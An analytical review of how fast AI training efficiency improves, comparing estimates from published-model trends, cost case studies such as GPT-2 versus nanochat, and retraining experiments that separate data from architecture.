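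Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different scale, the time horizon defined by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 2.8. At that rate, compute would have had to grow nearly fourteenfold a year to explain the trend alone. It grew about fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for software. The 95% interval for the software factor is roughly 2 to 37, and Whitfill and colleagues warn against relying too much on a relationship between compute and horizon estimated from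 two model families.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher applied the least-compute method to models from 2023 to 2025, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for each of a dozen thresholds on the index. The median slope was a factor of 16 a year, and the average was about 60 when Scher weighted the lines by how reliable he judged them to be. After taking other studies into account, Scher settled on a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

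Scher distinguishes this catch-up rate from progress at the frontier. Once a laboratory has built a model with some ability, others can train smaller models on its outputs, and they know the ability is achievable. Neither advantage helps a laboratory trying to surpass the best existing model, so catch-up may be considerably faster than progress at the frontier.

| Estimate | Data | Annual factor | Interval |
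|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%), later 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on 38 benchmarks, slope from 12 Llama models | 6 | 1–50 (range over three families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, slope from two families | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| Scher | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16 (median), about 60 (weighted) | 2–200 (80%, around an overall view of 20) |

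Anson Ho, the lead author of two of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Ho's personal best guess was that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho noted that at this rate the methods behind GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, should differ in efficiency by a factor of nearly a million, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better data and scale-dependent improvements could account for part of the gap.

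### Errors in the records

Laboratories often keep the training compute of their best models secret, so analysts have to estimate it. The least-compute method is especially sensitive to mistakes because it selects the lowest figures. If ten models appeared over a year, all trained with 10^24 FLOP, and each estimate was randomly too high or too low by a factor of two, the lowest figure so far would probably drop to half the true value within a few releases, which would look like progress. Scher's early runs gave a factor of 200 a year, largely because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong, and Scher corrected those figures by hand.

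Missing models also distort the estimates. One of Scher's lines starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 would have come first and probably used less, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including o1 would make the line start lower and fall less steeply.

A line fitted to a handful of models can also give absurd results. Scher's line for an index score of 45 is fitted to six models released within seven months, and its slope is a factor of 30,000 a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Methods don't improve that fast, and the gap arose because Grok 4 used much more compute than it needed to reach that level. Medians are safer than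 averages here. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

Developers may also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Newer models would then score higher without being more capable in general, and an analyst would count the difference as software progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they don't. Models were about two months of progress ahead on the reported benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is mildly reassuring, although the test covered only 19 recent benchmarks. Scher's index has a related bias, because it gives weight to skills such as using software tools, which developers barely trained for in 2023.

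Most compute figures leave out post-training. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the pretraining compute but uses the same amount again for reinforcement learning, the real reduction is fivefold. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute for most models in the analysis, but Grok 4 used far more. The figures also omit the compute that larger models used to write training text and the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer, which partly explains their higher scores. These omissions all make recent models appear to need less compute than they do. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study deliberately excludes gains from post-training, so it would understate total software progress.

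### When methods and budgets go together

A deeper problem with the time-term method is that it assumes all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that the quality of a laboratory's methods influences how much compute or data it uses. The formula then attributes to compute gains that came from better methods, or the reverse.

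A small example shows how this biases the result. Suppose a model gains one point for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and the larger of two laboratories always uses 100 times as much compute as the smaller. From one year to the next, both use ten times as much compute and improve their software tenfold, so each gains two points. The true rate of software progress is tenfold a year. In the table, a score of zero corresponds to the smaller laboratory's first-year compute with ordinary software.

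| | Small laboratory, years 1 and 2 | Large laboratory, years 1 and 2 | Points credited to tenfold compute | Estimated software progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal software | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 1 | 10 times |
| Large laboratory's software ten times better | 0, 2 | 3, 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 times |
| Small laboratory's software ten times better | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 0.5 | 1,000 times |

When the large laboratory has better software, it leads by three points in each year. An analyst who doesn't know about the software attributes the whole lead to having 100 times the compute, so each tenfold increase in compute appears to be worth 1.5 points. Of the two points gained between the years, 1.5 then seem to come from compute and only 0.5 from software. At that rate, the software gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If the small laboratory has the better software, the analyst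 undervalues compute, and the same steps give a factor of 1,000.

If better-funded laboratories also have better methods, as seems natural, the usual estimates are too low. The opposite pattern is also possible, because a laboratory with excellent methods may not need the largest training run to lead the market. Whitfill simulated both cases for data efficiency, using the dataset sizes and dates in Ho and colleagues' study. With a true growth rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

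The 2024 estimate may be too high. Experiments that hold methods constant give a data exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated growth rate of effective data is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that it could be about nine times too high. The rate would then fall from 0.90 to 0.10, and data efficiency would improve by about 10% a year instead of by a factor of 2.5. Ho and colleagues explain the low exponent differently. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and curves with very different exponents look alike over much of that range.

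Ho, Denain and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing models within a family, where methods stay the same while compute varies, but this makes their result depend on a few families. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose how much compute each method gets.

### Falling prices for running models

The five- to tenfold yearly fall in benchmark prices reported in *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, reflects the cost of running finished models rather than training them. The study multiplies the number of tokens a model reads and writes on a benchmark by the lowest market price, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and host. After they also removed the effect of cheaper chips, the remaining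 fall was about threefold a year.

That number happens to match the usual summary of Ho and colleagues' result, but the two measure different things. The cost of running a model depends on how many parameters it uses per token and how many tokens it writes, and developers can reduce it by using more compute in training. When the compute-optimal network in the earlier example is cut to half its size, each token takes about half as much compute to produce, but training takes 23% more compute to reach the same loss. An analyst who infers training efficiency from prices would record a twofold improvement when training had become less efficient. Distillation has a similar effect, because the price of a small model doesn't show how much compute was used to train its teacher.

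Prices also fell at different rates depending on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price for the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest leading models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as the models grew and reasoned for longer.

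### Progress on knowledge tests

Most of these estimates mix knowledge with reasoning, programming and other skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines six benchmarks separately. For each one, it estimates the best attainable score at each level of pretraining compute, defined as the score that 98% of models with that compute do not exceed. It fits this boundary to open-weight models from one period and checks whether models from the next period stay below it as often as expected.

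Newer models exceeded the old boundary on competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which depend heavily on knowledge, the share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the prediction. Before any post-training, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics. This suggests that recent software progress has improved reasoning more than knowledge, and that a factor of 10 a year would be too high for knowledge alone.

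The check is not very sensitive, though, because the later periods were only three months long. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, it falls by just 24% in three months. Progress does show up over a longer span. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI estimates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold reduction in the compute needed each year. Some of the gain may come from reasoning, because gpt-oss-20b works through a question before it answers and GPT-3 did not.

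## Case studies that split one cost reduction between hardware and software

For a few pairs of models, analysts know the chips, hours and rental prices of both training runs, so they can work out how much of the fall in cost came from cheaper computing and how much from needing less of it. The best-documented pair is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, and a model from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source training program. Reaching GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, roughly 590 times less. Cheaper chips probably account for a factor of about 5, fuller use of the chips for 2.5 to 5, and fewer operations for 22 to 44.

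### The nanochat comparison

The comparison uses the CORE score, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. The model in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) passed that score after 3.04 hours of training on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $3 per chip-hour. Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026) estimated GPT-2's training cost by multiplying 32 "TPU v3 chips" (Google's accelerators) by 168 hours and $8 an hour.

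Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggested that the total might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimising the program for the machine, and 8 from better data. Only the hardware factor is based on recorded data, Epoch AI's older trend of 30% a year, continued for seven years. The other three are guesses that fit the total, and Byrnes presents them as a sanity check.

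The large factor for data is plausible. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 XL* model card, OpenAI removed every Wikipedia page from that text, which can't have helped the model answer questions of fact. The nanochat model's training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value.

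### Recounting from chips and hours

The price factor can be checked against the chips' peak rates. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v3* documentation, one chip performs up to 123 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion. If OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, those chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^21 operations at peak rates, compared with 8.7 × 10^19 for the nanochat run. Peak compute would then have fallen 27-fold and the price per operation 21-fold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware would explain nearly half of the saving, compared with 28% in Byrnes's split.

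In that count, each chip is priced as if it were four. In 2019, a TPU v3 device, which contained four chips, rented for $8 an hour. TechTarget's *Google's Cloud TPU v2, v3 Pods accelerate ML training* (2019) gives a matching price of $32 an hour for 16 chips. The same confusion inflated a widely shared estimate of the cost of training XLNet, another language model, to $245,000. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) corrected it to about $61,000. Synced also repeats a press report that GPT-2 was using 256 TPU v3 cores at $256 an hour. Each chip has two cores, so that is 128 chips, or 32 devices at $8 an hour each. Karpathy's 32 "chips" were therefore most likely devices.

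If GPT-2 was trained on 128 chips, peak compute fell 110-fold and the price per unit of that compute fell 5.4-fold, close to Byrnes's factor of 6. The price factor would be the same if OpenAI had actually used only 32 chips, because each chip-hour cost $2 either way. But the bill for GPT-2 would have been only about $10,800, and the total cost reduction would have been 147-fold. A contemporary replication, *OpenGPT-2*, put the cloud cost of training from scratch at about $50,000, which fits the bill for 128 chips better.

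### Operations needed and operations wasted

The 110-fold fall in peak compute reflects both higher utilisation and a fall in the FLOP needed. The nanochat run took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, half of what its hardware could have performed at peak speed. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-2, but it can be estimated with the 6ND rule, which counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its training text had about 10.7 billion tokens, so one pass through the text took about 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP, more than twice nanochat's entire training run.

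Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data. One paper reports 12, citing GPT-2's developers, and another gives 20 or 100. Training would have used about 10% of the hardware's peak rate if GPT-2 made ten passes, and about 20% if it made twenty. The table shows the factor by which each quantity improved.

| | Byrnes's split | 128 chips, 10 passes | 128 chips, 20 passes | 32 chips, 10 passes |
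|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per dollar | 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Utilisation | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| FLOP needed | 40 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| Whole saving | 600 | 590 | 590 | 147 |

Byrnes's guesses are very close to the version with 20 passes. But a utilisation of 10% or 20% looks low for GPT-2. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists 30% for a training run on a single Nvidia chip in 2019, and 38% to 55% for several large runs since 2022. Another points out that TPUs usually come closer to their peak than Nvidia's chips do. OpenAI's program may have been inefficient, or it may have made about 30 passes or used fewer chips. Each explanation changes the split between utilisation and FLOP but leaves the price factor the same.

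Byrnes counts utilisation as a software gain. If it is counted as a hardware gain instead, a dollar bought 13 to 27 times as many useful FLOP in 2026 as in 2019 on the 128-chip count, and the FLOP needed fell 22- to 44-fold. Hardware and software then contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. The FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, well below the factor of about three that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models.

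Utilisation may have risen partly because training needed fewer operations. GPT-2's training ran on dozens of devices, while the nanochat run is small enough for one server and so avoids the slower links between servers.

### What rental prices hide

A rental price covers electricity, servers and the seller's profit as well as the chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns that a technology company's internal cost of computing can differ greatly from the price it charges customers. Suppose a cloud company charged twice its costs in 2019 and 1.2 times its costs in 2026. Thinner margins would then account for a factor of 1.7 in the 5.4-fold fall in price, and lower costs for the remaining factor of 3.2.

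Discounts affect the hardware factor even more. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute trained Grover-Mega, a model the size of GPT-2, for $0.30 per TPU core-hour, when the list price was $1. Karpathy's later nanochat run, at $48, would have cost about $15 on spot instances, spare machines that the provider can reclaim at short notice. The hardware factor falls from 5.4 to 1.6 if the 2019 discounted price is compared with the 2026 list price, and rises to 17 if the 2019 list price is compared with the spot price. Comparing two list prices gives nearly the same factor as comparing two discounted prices, so the comparison is usable as long as both prices are of the same kind.

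None of this affects the FLOP count, but it changes the shares of the total saving attributed to utilisation and to FLOP, so the factors themselves are more informative than a percentage split.

### Faster training on the same chips

Holding the chips fixed removes the price problem. In early 2026 Karpathy and a collaborator cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 3.04 to 2.02 hours in five weeks, all on one server with eight H100s. Switching most of the arithmetic to 8 bits and slightly enlarging the network together saved 4%, processing more text per training step saved another 5%, and replacing the dataset with Nvidia's ClimbMix saved 27%. The final model beat GPT-2's score by a narrower margin than the model before it did, so the 27% may slightly overstate the new dataset's contribution.

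Karpathy chose the target long after OpenAI had trained GPT-2. Contributors to nanochat know the score they have to beat, try many changes and keep the ones that help the model reach it sooner. The $73 covers only the successful run. OpenAI was building the largest language model it could and had no particular reason to cheaply reach a CORE score, which did not yet exist. The gain would probably be smaller in a comparison with a model whose developers had tried hard to save compute.

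In an intermediate case between the two runs, Karpathy spent $672 in 2024 to match GPT-2's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) splits the saving since 2019 into a factor of about 10 from hardware prices, a factor of about 3 from fewer FLOP, and a remaining factor of a little over 2 from better utilisation.

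The hardware factor looks too large because Gundlach uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which includes a doubling from sparsity that pretraining can't normally use. Without that doubling, the hardware factor is about 5 and the remainder doubles. Gundlach also assumes ten passes for GPT-2, partly because twenty left no room for any gain in utilisation. After the correction, twenty passes leave room for a gain of about a factor of two, so this is no longer a reason to prefer ten.

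Gundlach attributes much of the saving in FLOP to the 2024 replication's use of fresh text, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 repeatedly on the same 40 gigabytes. Gundlach suspects that improving the quality of the text, without adding more of it, reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of only 2 to 4. If so, OpenAI could have saved a good deal of compute in 2019 just by collecting more pages of the same kind. Byrnes's factor of 8 for "better data" includes the effects of both quantity and quality.

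### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. On the main track, the model may use about 124 million parameters per token and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text from a fixed web collection. Entrants publish their code and training curves. Because the chips, dataset and target stay the same, new records can't be due to cheaper hardware or better text.

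Entrants can still save time without saving FLOP. In 2024 one contestant cut the record time by 9% by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. To see how much such gains matter, Gundlach had AI systems estimate the FLOP behind each record from its log. Training became about thirty times cheaper overall, and reductions in FLOP accounted for all but a factor of about 1.1. Changes to the network's architecture made the largest contribution, although Gundlach assigned each record to a single category even when it combined several changes.

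The gap between FLOP and time savings is larger on a second track, which trains a network of about 350 million parameters, but FLOP savings still account for most of the improvement there. The gap on the main track is small partly because the 2024 baseline already used efficient code, including FlashAttention, which reduces how much data moves inside the chip. GPT-2's original program had much more room for this kind of improvement, which is consistent with the factor of 2.5 to 5 for utilisation.

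Gundlach converts the thirtyfold gain into an annual factor of 1.6 by spreading it over the seven years since GPT-2. The competition had been running for only about two years, and spreading the gain over that period would give an annual factor above 5. Neither rate is quite right for the field as a whole, because contestants could apply years of published ideas to an old design within months, and they also found new ones.

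Keller Jordan, the competition's founder, has acknowledged that some of the tricks work only for small networks. When researchers applied the speedrun methods to a network of 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar but slightly smaller. Even that network is tiny by current standards. The nanochat run used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into Apertus 70B, and Karpathy likens talking to the resulting model to talking to a kindergartener. Small runs also miss most of the gain from scale-dependent improvements, so a factor of 1.6 a year at this size is compatible with a higher one at the frontier.

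### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

A larger-scale comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and its gpt-oss-20b of 2025, bears more directly on knowledge. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, so better chips cannot explain the newer model's higher MMLU score. To convert that gain in score into a saving in compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute across the GPT models that don't reason before answering, and used the trend to estimate how much more compute an older model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b.

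The resulting two- to fivefold saving a year compounds to between 32-fold and 3,000-fold over the five years. If performance per dollar grew by 30% to 49% a year, as chip records suggest, hardware added a further factor of 4 to 7. Software therefore accounts for at least 60% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale, probably a larger share than in the nanochat case.

The conversion could be wrong in either direction. Later GPT models had better methods and data as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and understates the software saving. But part of gpt-oss-20b's higher score comes from reasoning before it answers, which makes the saving look too large.

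The newer models in both pairs may also have benefited from compute that is not included in either total. Hugging Face selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu with a filter trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B, a model far larger than anything nanochat trains. OpenAI has not disclosed the text used to train gpt-oss-20b, but developers now commonly include text written by larger models. Once such a dataset exists, thousands of projects can use it to reduce their own training compute. OpenAI could not have saved compute this way in 2019, because no one had yet trained the larger models.

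## Experiments that retrain older and newer models and datasets

When a new model matches an old one with less compute, its developers have usually changed both the design and the training text. Researchers can separate the two effects by training old and new versions and changing one thing at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared designs on the same text and traced most of the gain to a single change of architecture, whose advantage grows with compute. In a 2026 experiment, researchers combined old and new designs with old and new datasets and found that better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The results seem to conflict partly because the 2025 study measured prediction loss, while the 2026 experiment used question-answering tests. Both studies used networks far smaller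 than commercial ones.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold fall in required compute that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published models. They began with ablations, in which they took a modern network, returned one component to its older form, retrained the network and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They trained every network on C4, a public collection of web pages, so better training text could not contribute to the gains.

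Most components made little difference, and no single change reached a compute multiplier of four. The schedule by which training steps shrink changed the compute needed by less than 5%. Normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, and moving it from after each layer's computation to before it gave a compute multiplier of 1.87. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each parameter, gave a multiplier of 1.67.

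The gains also overlap. In the revised version of November 2026, multiplying the gains from each change gives 21.7, but all the changes together reduced the compute needed only 7.9-fold. Several of the changes probably fix the same problem, such as unstable training, so each helps less once the others are in place.

Some improvements are hard to test in tiny networks, so Gundlach and colleagues relied on other studies for these. They assumed a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers. Multiplied by the measured factor, which was 6.3 in the first version, these gave a total of about 60, and 22,000 is more than 350 times as large.

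In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that the ablations cover only six of more than forty innovations. The untested ones come from recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 and include Muon, an optimiser that the commenter credits with a factor of about 2. A coauthor of the paper replied that these innovations fall outside the period it covers, which ends in early 2023. The objection is still partly valid, because many small improvements can multiply to a large one. Closing the gap would take fourteen or fifteen further improvements of a factor of 1.5 each if they didn't overlap, and more than twenty if they overlapped as much as the tested ones did.

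### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found a different explanation in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017, reads one token at a time and must store everything it will need later in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its input. They trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach the same loss as an LSTM, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

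On a graph with logarithmic axes, each design's loss falls along a roughly straight line as compute grows, once the loss of a perfect predictor has been subtracted. Suppose the LSTM's remaining loss is aC^(−r) and the Transformer's is bC^(−s). Asking how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute C gives the compute multiplier:

M(C) = (a/b)^(1/r) × C^(s/r − 1)

The multiplier grows with compute if the Transformer's line is steeper, but if the two lines have the same slope, the exponent of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a slope s of about 0.094. In their projections, the multiplier grows by 63% a year while the compute of leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, which implies that M is proportional to C^0.34 and that r is about 0.07.

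With slopes like these, a single old invention can look like steady yearly progress as compute grows. The table covers a case in which compute keeps growing and nobody invents anything else. It starts from the paper's first estimate of the Transformer's advantage, a factor of 91 at the scale of the largest models of 2017.

| Years after 2017 | Training compute, 2017 = 1 | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the 2017 Transformer |
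|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 240 | 1 |
| 4 | 310 | 640 | 1 |
| 6 | 5,500 | 1,700 | 1 |

An analyst who compares each year's models with an LSTM would report that algorithms improve by 63% a year, but would find no algorithmic progress when comparing the same models with the 2017 Transformer. A rate of progress is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst specifies the older method used for comparison and the amount of compute.

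The first version's projections, extended to about 10^23 FLOP, the scale the paper assigns to leading models in 2025, gave a total gain of 21,400-fold. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the Chinchilla factor without new training runs. They assumed the published Chinchilla formula was correct and worked out the loss a developer would get by following the earlier rule, which prescribed larger networks and less text. Their formula gives a saving of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23.

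The efficiency gain is much smaller if compute is held fixed. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, compares the 21,400-fold gain with the 155-fold gain that a developer would have seen by staying at 10^18 FLOP throughout. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

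For even smaller models, algorithms improved less than hardware did. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 20-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold for chips under Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew 41% a year, which compounds to almost the same figure, 31-fold. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper made this comparison at 10^18 FLOP, which doesn't fit its projection of a 155-fold gain at that scale.

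Mixtures of experts may be another scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from them as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two papers that estimate larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The gain grows with compute in both papers. The two estimates differ considerably, but if either is roughly right, the ablations understate how much this design contributes to large models.

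### Extrapolating from tiny networks

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the paper takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute of leading models in 2023. The projection therefore covers more than five orders of magnitude, and a small error in slope changes the result greatly. The two gains in the first version, 6.3 and 26, imply a multiplier that grows with compute C as C^0.42, whereas the projected 63% a year implies C^0.34. Starting from 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the higher exponent gives a gain of about 5,900 in 2023 and the lower one about 2,100.

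Gundlach and colleagues have since reduced their estimate by about half.

| | First version (2025) | Revised version (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over an LSTM at the smallest scale | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Gain at the larger measured scale | 26 | 29 |
| Projected gain at the compute of 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| Projected total by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Factor still missing from 22,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

In the revised version's sensitivity analysis, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 under one set of variations and from 17 to 2.16 million under a wider one. The new abstract gives no total and states only that the projections can account for most of the gains. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published at the 2026 ICML conference still gives a total of 6,930 and attributes close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent innovations.

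An estimate at an intermediate scale suggests that the projected line may be too steep. Sanderson and colleagues, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, put the Transformer's advantage at 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. The projections already give 77- or 91-fold at the 2017 level of compute. A two- to fourfold difference is small by this field's standards, but the projection continues for several more orders of magnitude.

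A badly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the gap. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The researchers put equal effort into tuning the learning rates of both designs, but they could not search every setting at every size, and few others have studied how LSTMs scale. Similarly, many researchers believed that plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap between them. On the other hand, all the networks read only 128 tokens at a time. Transformers gain little from their ability to look far back in such short passages, so longer passages might widen their lead.

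In the experiments, the Transformer's lead grew about fourfold as compute grew thirtyfold. Its size at 10^22 FLOP is much less certain. The largest network had only 29 million parameters, too few to hold most factual knowledge, so the results also provide little evidence about that kind of knowledge.

### Seven designs and seven datasets

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that varied the training text as well. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one openly published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings). The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, imitates GPT-2's training text and has about 9 billion tokens. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers filtered it with a trained classifier.

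The researchers trained networks at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and varied the number of parameters at each budget to find the best size. All the networks used GPT-2's tokenizer and read passages of the same length. The researchers compared them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on any one collection of text would have favoured networks trained on similar text. They then measured how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of the 2019 recipe and dataset.

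At the largest budget, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the sum of the two reductions. The yearly factors were 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes. Replacing both gave a factor of 1.57 a year, close to the 1.6 to 1.7 found in the nanochat case. Byrnes's guesses for that case, a factor of 5 for learning algorithms and 8 for data, were also fairly close to these results.

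Together, the newer datasets and recipes reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years (11- to 20-fold within the reported error range of one standard deviation either way). This is much less than the roughly 44-fold saving (12.0 × 3.7) expected if the two gains were fully independent. The joint figure implies that a developer who already has the newest dataset would save about 20% of the compute (a factor of 1.25) by switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one, rather than the 73% implied by the separate 3.7-fold gain.

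The researchers nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, then fitted a formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score. The formula explains 88% of the variation. This fit is compatible with a shortfall in the joint gain, because a formula can fit most of the 49 scores well and still overestimate the score for the newest recipe with the newest dataset. Also, adding a fixed number of points is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same rate for every combination.

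The shortfall may also be partly due to scale. With the newest data, a network reaches the reference score at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP instead of 10^19, and newer recipes may save less compute at that smaller scale. Measured in logarithms, the joint gain is about 71% of the sum of the separate gains, and 67% in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

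The error ranges leave out some uncertainty. The researchers mainly tuned the learning rate, and they ran each combination in the full grid only once. The result also depends on the single recipe and dataset chosen for each year. The Pile, a 2020 collection that mixes web pages with scientific papers, patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. A network trained on patents may well have learned things that OLMES doesn't test.

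### Whether most progress comes from data

Before this experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, considers Millidge's argument the best one for that view. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Between the two models, developers moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected and machine-written text that covers the skills they want, including those that benchmarks measure. Developers also pay heavily for this data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

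Millidge compares the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which may partly reflect people's growing familiarity with the kinds of problems on the tests. Llama 2 might still know more than Qwen3 about subjects that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

These observations don't isolate the effect of data quality. Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Much of the money spent on data goes to post-training rather than pretraining. Millidge therefore proposed training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, and expected the datasets to matter more than the recipes. The 2026 grid supports that prediction, at least for small networks and easy tests.

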